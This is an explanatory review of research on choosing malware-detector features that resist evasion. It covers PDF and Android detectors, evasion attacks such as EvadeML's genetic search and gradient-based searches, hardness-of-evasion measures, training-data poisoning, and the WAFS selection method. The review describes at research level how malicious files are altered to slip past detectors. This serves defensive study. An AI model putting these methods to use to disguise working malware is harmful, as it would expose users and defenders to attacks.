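# Choosing malware-detector features that attackers cannot easily change

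## Detectors, features and attacks that change the file

Malware is software, or a document containing software, written to do harm on the machine that opens it. Antivirus programs traditionally recognise it by signatures, which are fixed patterns copied from known samples. A small change to a known sample can be enough to defeat a signature. With machine learning, researchers instead collect many files already labelled malicious or benign, measure the same properties in each, and let an algorithm fit a rule that separates the two groups. The properties are called features, and the rule is the detector, which much of the literature calls a "classifier".

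Such detectors can be extremely accurate on files whose authors did not try to evade them, but malware authors can adapt. *Automatically Evading Classifiers* (Xu, Qi and Evans, 2016) attributes this weakness to the features: malicious training files differ from benign ones in many ways unrelated to the harm they do, and a learning algorithm picks up those differences along with the essential ones. In an evasion attack, the attacker changes these incidental properties to escape detection while keeping the malware working. Robust feature selection tries to make this harder by choosing features that attackers cannot change so easily.

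### From a PDF file to a score

Much of the research uses PDF files. A PDF has a header that gives the format version, a body that holds the content as objects, a table that indexes those objects, and a trailer that gives the starting point for the program reading the file. Some objects are simple, such as numbers and strings. Others are containers: arrays, dictionaries (sets of named entries) and streams (longer runs of data, often compressed). Objects refer to one another, starting from a root object called the Catalog. These references form a graph with loops, because a page also points back to its parent. Detectors usually reduce the graph to a tree by keeping only the shortest route to each object.

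A small PDF can contain a script that runs as soon as someone opens the file. The root of such a file, called the Catalog, has a Pages entry, which leads to the list of pages and their Count, and an OpenAction entry, in which S gives the type of action and JS holds the script. *Detection of Malicious PDF Files Based on Hierarchical Document Structure* (Šrndić and Laskov, 2013) describes a file by its structural paths, which are the sequences of names from the root to each end point. Here the paths are /Pages/Count, /OpenAction/S and /OpenAction/JS. A toy detector might have five features, which record whether a file contains /Metadata, /Pages/Count, /OpenAction/S, /OpenAction/JS and /AcroForm/XFA (a kind of form). With 1 for present and 0 for absent, this file becomes the vector (0, 1, 1, 1, 0). The detector uses only these five digits, so its result does not depend on what the script does.

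The simplest scoring rule is linear. Each feature has a weight, and the score is

f(x) = w·x − ρ,

the sum of the weights of the features present, minus a threshold ρ. A positive score means malicious. With invented weights of −1.5, −0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.0 and a threshold of 0.5, the small PDF scores 1.0, so the detector flags it. If its author adds metadata, the first digit becomes 1, the score falls to −0.5 and the file passes as benign with its script untouched.

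Šrndić and Laskov's own detector uses a support vector machine (SVM), an algorithm that places the boundary so as to leave the widest gap between the two classes. Its nonlinear form compares a new file x with selected training files xᵢ:

f(x) = Σ αᵢ yᵢ k(x, xᵢ) − ρ.

Here yᵢ is +1 for a malicious training file and −1 for a benign one, αᵢ is a learned weight, and k measures similarity. They chose the radial basis function, k = exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²). When features are 0 or 1, the squared distance is the number of features on which two files differ, so with their setting of γ = 0.0025, a training file that differs in 100 features still contributes about 78% of its full weight. Features no longer have fixed weights, so the effect of adding metadata depends on what else the file contains.

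### Error rates

A detector's true-positive rate is the share of malicious files it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of benign files it flags by mistake. In their main laboratory experiment, Šrndić and Laskov caught 38,163 of 38,207 malicious PDFs, a true-positive rate of 99.885%, and wrongly flagged 10 of 90,834 benign ones, a false-positive rate of 0.011%. At that rate, a mail filter that checks a million benign PDFs a day would raise about 110 false alarms. Their introduction gives the false-positive rate as 0.0001%, which looks like the proportion 0.0001 with a percent sign added by mistake.

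These figures somewhat overstate the detector's performance. Šrndić and Laskov counted a file as malicious only if at least five antivirus engines flagged it, and they discarded files flagged by one to four engines, which left some of the hardest cases out of the test.

Lowering the threshold ρ catches more malware but also produces more false positives. The ROC curve plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate over all thresholds. The area under it (AUC) equals the chance that a randomly chosen malicious file scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, so an AUC of 1 means perfect ranking. A detector with a high AUC can still perform poorly at the very low false-positive rates needed in practice.

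### Filter, wrapper and embedded selection

A PDF can contain any number of different paths, so a detector's designer has to choose which to keep. Filter methods rank or discard features by a statistic computed before any training. Šrndić and Laskov kept only paths that occur in at least 1,000 of their files, which cut over 9 million paths to 6,087. They deliberately ignored whether those files were malicious, arguing that choosing the paths that best separate malicious from benign files would tie the detector to one dataset and give attackers a list of benign-looking features to add.

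A wrapper method retrains and scores the detector for each candidate set of features. This accounts for how features work together but takes a lot of computation. With 6,087 features there are 2 to the power 6,087 possible sets, and even a greedy search that adds the best remaining feature one at a time would train 603,750 detectors to pick the first hundred. A wrapper method can also select for any property that can be computed, including resistance to attack.

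Embedded methods select features during training. The usual example is sparse regularisation, which adds a penalty proportional to the total size of the weights. The penalty pushes many weights to exactly zero, so the model ignores the corresponding features.

In their ordinary form, all three aim at accuracy on past data. A property that nearly every known malicious file shares will do well under any of them, even if a malware author could remove it in one minute.

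### Changing the vector and changing the file

To find out how a detector stands up to evasion one needs an attack, and the convenient way is to skip the file. Tong, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, call this a feature-space model: the simulated attacker changes feature values directly and pays for, or has a limit on, the size of the change. In their version the attacker starts from the vector x_M of a malicious file and looks for a vector x that minimises

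f(x) + λ c(x_M, x),

where f is the detector's score, c is the squared distance between the two vectors, and λ sets the price of change. A small λ means a strong attacker. For features of 0 and 1, c counts the flipped digits.

The toy detector shows what goes wrong. Adding metadata lowers the score by 1.5 and costs λ. Deleting the script lowers it by 1.2 and also costs λ. At any λ below 1.2 the simulated attacker does both, and ends up with the vector of a harmless document. Nothing in the formula separates a change that hides the malware from a change that destroys it. (A later remedy is to hold fixed the "conserved" features, those whose change on its own breaks the malicious function.)

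A problem-space attack, which Tong and colleagues call realizable, changes the actual file and must leave it working. A feature-space attack can produce vectors that don't correspond to any file. Tong and colleagues give the example of one feature that records whether an object is present and another that records file size. Adding the object and changing nothing else makes the file larger, so an attacker may be unable to produce a file with the object present and a smaller size. A PDF's tree structure also links features, since deleting an object deletes everything below it.

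Conversely, a large change in feature space can be easy for an attacker to make. Xu and colleagues moved one malicious PDF far in feature space by adding ordinary pages from benign documents. The file went from 1 page to 68, from 11 objects to 230, from no fonts to 70, and from about 36,000 bytes to about 504,000. Its score from the detector PDFRate fell from 0.998 to 0.43, below the usual cut-off of 0.5, while its malicious behaviour stayed the same. The change in the number of fonts had the largest effect on the score, apparently because malware authors rarely put text in their files, while nearly every real document has some.

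### What a real attack has to satisfy

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, turned these observations into a general scheme. Feature extraction is a function φ that takes a file z to a vector x = φ(z). For software it generally has no inverse: many files share a vector, and some vectors have no file. Nor is it differentiable, so an attacker cannot trace a desired change in the score back to a change in the file, as one can with the pixels of an image. They call this the inverse feature-mapping problem. An attack therefore has to search among files, and they list four kinds of constraint that its designer should state:

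- Available transformations: what the attacker can do to the file automatically, for example add code but never remove it.
- Preserved semantics: what the changed file must still do. No general procedure can decide whether two programs are equivalent, so Pierazzi and colleagues define this by a set of tests that both versions must pass.
- Plausibility: whether the result looks genuine to a person who inspects it.
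- Robustness to preprocessing: which clean-up steps outside machine learning, such as stripping out code that never runs, the attack must survive.

Meeting these constraints also changes features that the attacker did not intend to change. A program that calls a new function needs valid inputs for the call and any code the function depends on, and each may show up as a feature. If the attacker aimed for x + δ, the resulting file has features x + δ + η, where η is the change due to these side effects. The side effects can raise or lower the detector's score.

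Pierazzi and colleagues also prove that a working problem-space attack exists only if a feature-space attack exists within the limits that the real constraints place on feature values. The converse needs an extra condition, roughly that the attacker knows a valid way to produce every permitted change. The first result is more useful to a defender, because if no permitted change to the feature vector crosses the decision boundary, no change to the file will either. But the permitted changes have to include everything a real attacker can do. A limit of twenty flipped features, for example, gives no assurance against an attacker who can add as much benign content as they like.

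Pierazzi and colleagues' Android experiment supports this. They transplanted code from benign apps into malicious ones to evade DREBIN, a linear detector, and Sec-SVM, a hardened version that spreads its weights evenly so that evasion takes more feature changes. Every app that their tool processed without crashing evaded both detectors. Evading Sec-SVM took more added features, but inserting the code still usually took under 100 seconds per app. They conclude that counting changed features overestimates the robustness of the defence. They assumed the worst case, an attacker with complete knowledge of the detector, and to check that the altered apps still worked, they relied mainly on the design of the transplant and on starting the apps on an emulator. Even so, the result is a reason for caution about any measure based on such counts, including hardness of evasion, which is the average minimum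 number or difficulty of changes needed to get a malicious sample past a detector.

### Four PDF detectors

The PDF experiments compare four detectors, which differ mainly in their features.

| Detector | What a feature records | Features | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | Presence of a structural path | 6,087 | 0 or 1 |
| Hidost | Presence of a merged structural path | 961 | 0 or 1 |
| PDFRate-R | A measurement of metadata or content | 135 | Real numbers |
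| PDFRate-B | Whether that measurement is non-zero | 135 | 0 or 1 |

SL2013 is Šrndić and Laskov's detector. Hidost is its successor, and merges paths that mean the same thing: /Pages/Kids/Resources and /Pages/Kids/Kids/Resources both lead to the resources of a page, and differ only in how deeply the document nests its page list. Merging shrinks the feature set and also closes a gap, because content under an unusual path would otherwise match none of the listed features. (Xu and colleagues write "Hidost" for the detector with 6,087 paths, so their results under that name belong to SL2013.)

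Smutz and Stavrou presented PDFRate in *Malicious PDF Detection Using Metadata and Structural Features* (2012). They defined its features by hand: file size, author, creation date, and the counts and positions of particular keywords. Only 135 of the 202 features are public, so researchers use a re-implementation called Mimicus. Tong and colleagues used the SVM version, which rescales each feature to have mean zero, and made a second version that turns every non-zero feature value into 1.

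That crude step removes much of the attacker's ability to change the features. In the PDF with the added pages, the rise from 11 objects to 230 disappears, as does the growth in file size, because both values were already non-zero and so stay at 1. The fonts still register as a single change from 0 to 1.

### EvadeML

Xu and colleagues built EvadeML to test PDF detectors with real files. It treats the detector as a black box, so it needs the score of each file it submits but no knowledge of the weights or training data. It uses genetic programming, a trial-and-error search modelled on natural selection. The search starts from an original malicious PDF, called the seed, and produces a batch of variants by randomly deleting objects, inserting objects from benign documents, or swapping one object for another. It keeps the variants that score as more benign, varies them again, and repeats until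 one passes the detector or the search reaches its limit.

Most random edits break something, so every variant also goes through a sandbox, an isolated virtual machine that opens the file in a real PDF reader and records what happens. EvadeML compares the web addresses and hosts that the variant tries to contact with those of the seed. If the variant no longer behaves like the seed, it gets the lowest possible rating, whatever the detector's score. Xu and colleagues also tried tools that only look for a malicious payload inside the file, but these passed many variants that no longer worked.

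By the criteria of Pierazzi and colleagues, EvadeML is strong on transformations and preserved semantics. It can do more than add content, which was all that many earlier attacks could do, and it runs the file to check that its behaviour is preserved. It is weak on plausibility, because it only requires that the PDF still opens, and on robustness to preprocessing, because some of its successes depend on superficial features, such as fonts, that a defender could remove or ignore.

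The sandbox also limits which files the attack was tested on. Of 10,980 malicious PDFs in a public archive, only 1,414 showed network activity when Xu and colleagues ran them, and further checks left 500 seeds. Each exploits one of two old flaws in Adobe's PDF reader. EvadeML produced an evading variant of every seed against both PDFRate and SL2013. Tong and colleagues later found that the original code had extracted the wrong feature vectors for SL2013. After they corrected it, the attack failed on 16% of their test seeds, so SL2013 was still easy to evade.

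That 16% is SL2013's evasion robustness, the share of malicious test files for which a particular attack fails within a particular search budget. Xu and colleagues state that a successful attack proves a detector weak, but that a longer search or a person working by hand might succeed where an attack has failed.

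## Measuring how hard a detector is to evade

A measure less tied to one particular attack than evasion robustness is how far a malicious file must move before the detector calls it benign. Let x be the file's feature vector, x′ the changed vector, g the detector's score (positive for malicious) and c(x′, x) the cost of the change. Minimum-cost evasion is then the problem

x* = the x′ with the smallest c(x′, x) such that g(x′) < 0.

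Hardness of evasion is the average of c(x*, x) over malicious samples. Battista Biggio, Giorgio Fumera and Fabio Roli introduced it for detectors that average several linear ones. *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks* (Zhang, Chan and colleagues, 2020; first published in 2015) later used it to choose features.

For a linear detector with features of 0 and 1, the minimum number of changes is easy to find by ranking the possible changes from the largest drop in score to the smallest, then making them in that order until the score is negative. For the small PDF with the script, the minimum is one, because adding metadata is enough.

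Finding the smallest change that evades a nonlinear detector requires a search. Zhang and colleagues use gradient descent to lower the detector's score until the sample passes as benign, then move the sample back towards the original for as long as it still passes. They run the search twice, starting from the malicious sample and from the nearest benign one, because a search can get stuck where the score is flat. They keep the result closer to the original. The search may still miss the smallest change, in which case the detector looks harder to evade than it is.

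An average can also mislead. If evading one detector takes five changes for every sample, and evading another takes nine changes for half the samples and one for the rest, both detectors have a hardness of five. But an attacker who can choose which malware to send would much prefer the second, because half the samples need only one change.

### Counting changes or measuring distance

The result depends on how c measures change. The ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute changes, which for features of 0 and 1 is the number of features changed. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance, often squared. Zhang and colleagues recommend ℓ1 when it is easier for an attacker to change a few features a lot, and ℓ2 when it is easier to change many features slightly.

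Squared distance has a mathematical advantage. For a linear detector g(x) = w·x + b, the nearest point on the boundary is

x′ = x − g(x) w / ‖w‖²,

at a distance of g(x)/‖w‖, so no search is needed. The formula spreads the change over all features in proportion to their weights, which makes sense for measurements that can vary continuously. A spam email, however, cannot contain 0.44 of a word. For words and for the presence of objects in a file, counting is the better choice.

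### How selection can weaken a detector

Suppose a spam filter checks for eight words, each with weight 1, and has a bias of −3.5. A message with all eight scores 4.5, and the spammer has to remove five words to bring the score below zero. Suppose also that every past spam message contained all eight words and no legitimate message contained any. A procedure that selects for accuracy can then drop six words as redundant. It might give the remaining two a weight of 2 each and set the bias to −1. The new filter also classifies every past message correctly, but removing two words now defeats it.

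The six extra words were redundant on past data, but the spammer had to change them too in order to evade the detector. If every feature is 0 or 1 and the detector labels at least one combination benign, hardness of evasion cannot exceed the number of features kept, so it must be low when the set is very small.

### Replacing one feature with another

Dropping a feature can also make a detector easier to evade. Li and Vorobeychik (2014), in *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification*, studied attackers who replace a feature with another that serves the same purpose. A spammer can write "cash" for "money", or misspell "clearance" as "claerance". In a malicious script, one Unix command can often replace another. If feature selection has removed the substitute, the detector cannot register it.

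Li and Vorobeychik compared two measures of the attacker's effort. One was a weighted count of changed features. The other grouped words into equivalence classes, such as all variants within two letters of each other, and treated a substitution within a class as taking little effort. On the Enron email collection, the second measure gave much lower values, and the gap widened as the classes grew. A threat model that leaves out substitution therefore makes a detector look safer than it is.

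They then tested feature selection directly. They ranked features by how much their frequency differed between malicious and benign examples and kept the top n. For Enron, they varied n from 5 to 1,000 out of 3,000 words, with 3,172 training emails and 2,000 test emails in each of five rounds. They repeated the experiment on another spam collection, Ling-spam, and on a set of internet advertisements, using four kinds of detector: naive Bayes, two SVMs and a neural network. A simulated attacker with a limited number of queries replaced each malicious test example with the evading version it could find that required the least change, or left the example unchanged if that version required too much change.

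Error was usually lowest with a moderate number of features when there was no attacker, and the best number tended to be higher under both costs when there was an attacker. When malicious messages made up much of the traffic, evasion could account for most of the error.

Li and Vorobeychik's simplest remedy was to merge each equivalence class into one feature, so that any variant of a word counts as the word (Hidost's merged paths do something similar for PDFs). This worked well on Enron and rather poorly on Ling-spam. Their second remedy used an optimiser to choose weights that account for the attackers' best responses, with an ℓ1 penalty to limit the number of features. It had lower error than the alternatives on all three datasets. It also used more features when the attacker was allowed more queries, despite the penalty. This is some of the better evidence that small feature sets perform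 worse against a strong attacker, although all of these attacks changed feature vectors rather than working malware.

### When fewer features help

Wang, Liu and Chawla (2014) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *On Sparse Feature Attacks in Adversarial Learning*. They distinguish dense attacks, which may alter every feature, from sparse attacks, which alter only a few so that spam still reads as spam. They recommend sparse (ℓ1) regularisation as a defence against sparse attacks. The journal version, *Sparse Feature Attacks in Adversarial Learning* (2018), recommends the same defence. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless cite the 2014 paper among those showing that feature selection can make evasion easier.

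In *Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks through Embedded Feature Selection*, Bao, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018) describe the experiment behind the recommendation. An attacker altered the malicious examples and the detector was retrained on them, and these steps were repeated until nothing changed. Detectors with the ℓ1 penalty lost accuracy more slowly than detectors with an ℓ2 penalty, which shrinks weights without setting them to zero. Bao and colleagues object that the attacker chose features at random and that the experiment did not include a detector trained without a penalty. A random attacker will often waste changes on features with zero weight, which a competent attacker will avoid.

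There is also a mathematical reason to doubt that ℓ1 regularisation is the natural defence against sparse attacks. If an attacker can move every feature of a linear detector by at most ε, the score can fall by at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights. If the attacker instead has a total budget of ε to divide among features, the score can fall by at most ε times the largest absolute weight. The ℓ1 penalty shrinks the sum, so it protects most directly against small changes to everything. The spam filters show how much depends on the measure:

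| Smallest change that evades the filter | Eight words | Two words |
|---|---|---|
| Number of words removed | 5 | 2 |
| Share of the filter's words removed | 62.5% | 100% |
| Straight-line distance to the boundary | 1.59 | 1.06 |
| Equal shift in every feature | 0.56 | 0.75 |

The eight-word filter is harder to evade by the first and third measures, and the two-word filter by the other two. (The last two rows allow fractions of a word, as the formulas do.)

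Bao and colleagues use the second kind of measure to argue for small feature sets. They argue that the same change is proportionally larger when there are fewer features, so they divide the minimum distance by the largest distance possible with that number of features. They trained ℓ1-regularised logistic regression, a linear detector, on images of handwritten sevens and nines, on ransomware described by its system calls, and on PDFs described by 114 keywords. On all three, the normalised distance rose as the number of features fell. For the images, an aggregate score over three norms was about five times higher with 10 pixels than with all 784, while accuracy was about 4.5% lower. For ransomware, the score with 10 features was roughly 3.5 times the score with all 232, and accuracy was about 6% lower.

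Bao and colleagues say they disprove the claim that feature selection weakens security. But before they divided by the number of features to normalise it, their ℓ1 distance on the images was three times as large for the full model as for the 10-pixel one, which agrees with the earlier work. (Their figures are not quite consistent, since this division should give the small model a 26-fold advantage and they report a fourfold one.) They justify normalising by arguing that altered samples are easier to distinguish from genuine ones when there are fewer features, and the statistical difference they measure does grow. That helps a defender who runs a second detector to look for abnormal inputs. Without a second detector, changing two words is less work for a spammer than changing five, whatever fraction of the filter's features those words make up.

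Removing the right features can make a detector harder to evade even when difficulty is measured only by the number of changes needed. If the two-word filter had a third word, a friendly sign-off with weight −4, the spammer could leave both spam words in place and insert the sign-off, lowering the score from 3 to −1 with one change. Dropping that feature would raise the minimum from one change to two. Bao and colleagues suggest this asymmetric selection for malware, removing only features that indicate benign behaviour.

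The number of features alone is a poor guide to a detector's security. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) tested eight attacks on 200 malware samples that each detector had correctly flagged. A nearest-neighbour detector, which labels a file according to the most similar training files, failed on every sample when it used EMBER, a large standard set of features for Windows programs. With features chosen by hand for robustness, it withstood the attacks on 93.5% of samples. According to the paper, a large set contains more information for detection but also more fragile features for an attacker to use.

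### Looking for a cheaper measure

Computing hardness of evasion means attacking the detector once for every malicious sample, and a wrapper method has to repeat that for every candidate set. A measure that needed only the trained weights would save most of the work. The obvious candidate is weight evenness, the property that Sec-SVM relies on. With d features and the absolute weights sorted from largest to smallest, it is

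E = 2/(d − 1) · [d − Σₖ (|w₍₁₎| + … + |w₍ₖ₎|) / (|w₁| + … + |w_d|)],

where k runs from 1 to d. E is 1 when all weights are equal and 0 when a single feature has all the weight.

Zhang and colleagues trained 200 linear detectors on 200 distinct samples each and found almost no correlation between the two measures. They suggest this is because evenness uses no information about the data beyond the weights. For example, both spam filters have perfectly even weights, so E is 1 for each, but one takes five removals to evade and the other takes two. Changing the first filter's bias from −3.5 to −0.5 raises the minimum from five removals to eight and leaves E at 1. Under the original bias, a message that contains only four of the eight words takes one removal, but E is still 1.

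The experiment shows that evenness can't safely replace simulated attacks when choosing among similar detectors, as feature selection requires. It doesn't rule out other uses of evenness. Zhang and colleagues report only the correlation, and the 200 detectors, all trained in the same way, may have differed little in evenness.

Melis, Scalas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?*, had more success with a related idea. They compared five learning algorithms on two collections of Android apps, using the features of the detector DREBIN and attacks that only added features. They measured how evenly each decision depended on the features of the particular app, rather than looking at the weights. One of their methods multiplies the gradient for each feature by the feature's value, so a feature absent from the app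 contributes nothing. This measure of evenness correlated strongly with robustness. The plain gradient, which for a linear detector is just the weights, was unreliable, in line with Zhang and colleagues' result. However, Melis and colleagues measured evenness on malware that they had already altered to evade detection, so using the measure as they did still requires creating the attacks first.

Recent work still uses simple scores for individual features. *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors* (2026), which explicitly addresses evasion, scores each feature by adding its normalised importance to the detector and its normalised robustness. Robustness is high if disturbing the feature barely changes the detector's performance. This takes much less computation than attacking every candidate set, but because it treats features one at a time, it cannot distinguish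 a detector that fails after two changes from one that fails after five. In the eight-word filter, removing any single word from a full spam message leaves it flagged, so every word would look robust.

Other recent methods select features for purposes other than resisting evasion. *Adaptive Malware Detection using Sequential Feature Selection* (2025) trains a detector to request features one at a time and stop when it has enough to decide. The paper compares the method with existing ones, tests its design choices, analyzes the learned selection patterns and compares two learning architectures. It reports accuracy, precision, recall and F1, which combines precision and recall, but none of its evaluations tests evasion. The eight-word example suggests that such a test would be especially useful for a method designed to decide from fewer features.

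### Corrupting the selection itself

All of these measures assume that the defender's training data are sound. An attacker who can add samples can influence which features the defender selects, a form of poisoning. Attackers could realistically do this because defenders collect malware from machines left open to infection, and PDFRate's online service asked users to confirm or correct its labels.

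Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2015), in *Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?*, used PDF malware to test whether poisoned training data can corrupt feature selection. They attacked three embedded feature-selection methods, including LASSO, which fits a linear model with an ℓ1 penalty. Their simulated attacker designed each added sample to maximize the retrained model's error on clean data. With less than 5% of the training samples poisoned, LASSO's choice of features was almost random.

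That attack aimed to make the detector fail generally, which a defender might notice as falling accuracy. Xiao and colleagues also describe, but do not formalise, a more selective version in which the attacker steers selection towards features that are trivial to change later and leaves the detector otherwise working normally. Adding hardness of evasion to the selection criterion would not obviously prevent this, since the defender estimates hardness from the same training data.

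## Selecting features for accuracy and hardness of evasion together

Wrapper-based adversarial feature selection (WAFS) chooses features partly by how hard they make the detector to evade. Zhang and colleagues added a simulated attack on each detector that an ordinary wrapper method trains, so a set of features also scores higher if malicious samples need more or larger changes to evade detection.

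### The objective

Let θ be a list of zeros and ones, with a 1 for each feature the detector keeps. To keep m of the available features, WAFS looks for

θ* = the θ with the largest G(θ) + λS(θ), such that θ has exactly m ones.

G(θ) estimates how well a detector trained on those features performs when nobody attacks it. Zhang and colleagues used plain accuracy, though other performance measures would fit the formula. S(θ) is the same detector's hardness of evasion. λ sets the weight of S relative to G, and with λ = 0 the method becomes an ordinary wrapper.

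Each term offsets a weakness of the other. In the eight-word spam filter, including S helps keep words that selecting for accuracy alone would drop as redundant. Selecting for S alone would favour a detector that flags nearly everything, since almost no change gets a sample past it. Including G penalises such a detector because it misclassifies many legitimate samples.

WAFS estimates both terms by cross-validation. With five folds, it splits the training data into five parts, trains the detector on four, measures both terms on the fifth, and repeats until each part has been the test set once. The average of the five results is a fairer estimate than a measurement on the samples that trained the detector.

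### One feature at a time

WAFS searches greedily, in one of two directions. Forward selection starts with no features. At each step it tries adding each unused feature, computes G and S for every resulting set, and keeps the best set. Backward elimination starts with all the features and at each step drops the one whose removal leaves the best set. Both stop when the set has m features.

G always lies between 0 and 1, but S may be eight words in one application and a small fraction in another, and it also tends to change with the size of the set. WAFS therefore divides λ by the largest S among the candidates at that step. The score of candidate k is

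G_k + λ S_k / (largest S at this step),

so the security term runs from 0 to λ whatever the units. (The paper's text gives a slightly different example, dividing by the largest cost for any single malicious sample. The published algorithm uses the largest S among the candidates.)

Suppose λ is 0.5 and two candidates are left. Candidate A gives an accuracy of 0.98 and a hardness of four changes, and candidate B gives 0.97 and eight changes. The largest S is 8, so the scores are

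A: 0.98 + 0.5 × 4/8 = 1.23

B: 0.97 + 0.5 × 8/8 = 1.47.

WAFS picks B, while accuracy alone would pick A. B would still win if its accuracy were only 0.74, and at the original accuracies any λ above 0.02 would be enough for B to win. With λ at 0.5, a candidate whose hardness is 10% below the best needs five percentage points more accuracy to match the hardest candidate's score. Real candidates at the same step differ by a single feature, so their hardness probably differs much less than in this example, but this λ still gives hardness more weight than it may seem to.

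A greedy search can also miss useful combinations. Suppose every spam message contains all the selected words and no legitimate message contains any. A linear SVM then gives the words equal weight and places its boundary halfway between the two classes, so the spammer has to remove more than half of the words. That means one removal if the filter uses one word, two if it uses two or three, and three if it uses four. When forward selection has two words and considers a third, it finds no gain in hardness, although adding two words together would increase the number of removals to three. Averaging over varied messages will smooth out some of these steps, but neither version of WAFS is guaranteed to find the best set.

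### The simulated attack

For nonlinear detectors, Zhang and colleagues compute S with the gradient search already described. While the detector still flags the current point x′, each step lowers its score:

x′ ← x′ − t∇g(x′),

where ∇g is the gradient of the score and t is the step size. Once the point passes as benign, each step moves it back towards the original sample x:

x′ ← x′ − t∇c(x′, x).

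After each step it brings any value outside the permitted range back inside, and it stops when the cost has almost stopped changing or the steps run out. (As printed, the stopping rule would end the search at the first step that lowers the cost. It presumably needs an absolute value.)

For an SVM with the radial basis function, the gradient is

∇g(x) = −2γ Σ αᵢ yᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²)(x − xᵢ).

The exponential makes the influence of each training sample xᵢ fade quickly with distance. The gradient is close to zero far from all the training samples, so the search can stall when it starts from the malicious sample. The second starting point, the nearest benign sample, helps because the search already starts on the benign side and only has to get closer to x without crossing back.

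Words and keyword counts need a different version of the attack, because a small gradient step would land between permitted values. The number of queries needed to check every combination of nearby changes grows exponentially with the number of features, so the discrete attack tries only the features with the largest absolute gradients. It changes them one at a time, in the direction that should lower the objective, keeps the change that lowers it most, and repeats as necessary.

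Missing the smallest change is a more serious problem when the search is used for feature selection. WAFS compares many candidate sets and is more likely to select those with a high S, including sets where S is high only because the attack got stuck. The extra starting point reduces this risk for nonlinear detectors but doesn't remove it. Zhang and colleagues did not check their estimates against a stronger search.

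### The computation required

To choose 100 of 500 features by forward selection, WAFS scores 500 candidate sets at the first step, 499 at the second, and so on down to 401, for a total of 45,050. Backward elimination would score 120,200 sets to reach the same size, because it has to remove 400 features.

With five-fold cross-validation, the 45,050 candidate sets require training 225,250 detectors, and choosing the SVM's settings requires training more. In the spam experiment below, about 1,250 of the training emails were spam, so attacking each one once per candidate set would also take about 56 million attacks.

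Zhang and colleagues argue that this may be acceptable because defenders often select features before the detector goes into use. Their argument is reasonable for a few hundred features, but less convincing for detectors such as SL2013, which uses 6,087 structural paths, or where new malware forces frequent retraining.

### How to set λ

If λ is too large, the selected features detect malware poorly even without an attack, and if it is too small, detection falls quickly once an attack begins. Zhang and colleagues fixed the false-positive rate at 1% and accepted a loss of one percentage point in the true-positive rate without an attack. Within that limit, they chose the highest λ to catch as many attacked samples as possible.

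For spam they compared values of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 by cross-validation on the training set and chose 0.5. For PDFs they used 0.9. A defender could easily try a finer grid, and could also set a different tolerance, since an extra missed spam message usually matters less than an extra missed piece of malware.

The best λ also depends on the strength of the attack. For spam, Zhang and colleagues averaged the true-positive rate over attacks that changed 0 to 20 words. A λ that works well over that range may not be the best against a spammer who rewrites the whole message.

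### Testing with a limited attacker

For the tests, Zhang and colleagues gave the attacker a budget and asked how far it could lower the detector's score:

minimise ĝ(x′) such that c(x′, x) ≤ c_max.

Here ĝ is the detector that the attacker can study and c_max is the largest permitted change. ĝ is the real detector if the attacker has perfect knowledge, and otherwise a surrogate, which is a copy that the attacker trains on separate data. The real detector may still catch a sample that only just passes the surrogate, so the attacker changes the sample as much as c_max allows to pass by the widest possible margin.

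Raising c_max step by step gives a curve of detection against attack strength. This tests more than the quantity WAFS maximised, because the objective has changed and the limited attacker does not see the real detector. But the tests use the same gradient method and measure of change as the selection, which favours WAFS somewhat.

### Spam filtering

The spam experiment used the TREC 2007 email collection, which has 25,220 legitimate emails and 50,199 spam emails. Zhang and colleagues extracted more than 20,000 words from the first 5,000 emails and reduced them to 500 with a filter based on information gain, which measures how much a word helps tell spam from legitimate mail. Each of the 500 features recorded whether an email contained a particular word.

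They repeated the experiment five times, each time drawing 2,500 emails of each class from the rest of the collection and splitting them equally between training and testing. They compared WAFS with ordinary forward selection, using a linear SVM for both. The simulated spammer could change up to 20 words per message, either by disguising words that look like spam or by inserting words typical of legitimate mail. In the limited-knowledge test, the surrogate had 500 training emails.

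Without an attack, the two methods performed similarly. Ordinary selection was occasionally a little better, but the difference was not statistically significant. Under attack, WAFS was significantly better at every set size plotted (100, 200, 300 and 400 words), whether the attacker had perfect or limited knowledge. Spammers also had to change more words on average to evade the WAFS detectors, whatever the number of features.

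This is good evidence that the method works as designed. The resulting filter is still far from secure. Zhang and colleagues note that even an attacker who has only a surrogate, but knows which words the filter uses, may evade the real filter almost every time by changing up to 20 words.

The first reduction of the vocabulary may also have reduced robustness. Information gain does not measure resistance to attack, so the filter could have removed alternative spellings and other substitutes before WAFS was applied. Zhang and colleagues justify the reduction by saying that it did not significantly affect accuracy, but Li and Vorobeychik's work on word substitution showed that this is not enough to establish that security was unaffected.

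The 1% false-positive rate is also high for many uses. A mail system that scans a million legitimate messages a day would block 10,000 of them. To reduce that number, the defender has to raise the score at which the filter flags a message, so a spammer generally has to change fewer words to evade it. WAFS measured accuracy and hardness of evasion at the SVM's ordinary boundary, so a defender with a stricter limit on false alarms should measure them at the threshold the detector will use.

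### PDF keywords

For the second experiment, Zhang and colleagues used 5,591 legitimate and 5,993 malicious PDFs. They found 114 keywords in the first 1,000 files and counted how often each occurred. Very large counts could dominate the distance between files, so they capped each count at 100 and divided it by 100.

The experiment used an SVM with a radial basis function kernel and selected features by backward elimination. Each of the ten runs used 1,000 files drawn from the remaining data, half for training and half for testing. The simulated attacker could add up to 50 keywords to each malicious file but could not remove any, so each feature's original value x and modified value x′ had to satisfy x ≤ x′.

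Zhang and colleagues chose this constraint because removing an embedded object can corrupt a PDF, whereas the format's versioning mechanism makes it easy to append new objects. The constraint brings the feature-space attack closer to what a malware author can do, but they changed only the counts and did not build the corresponding PDFs or check that the files still worked.

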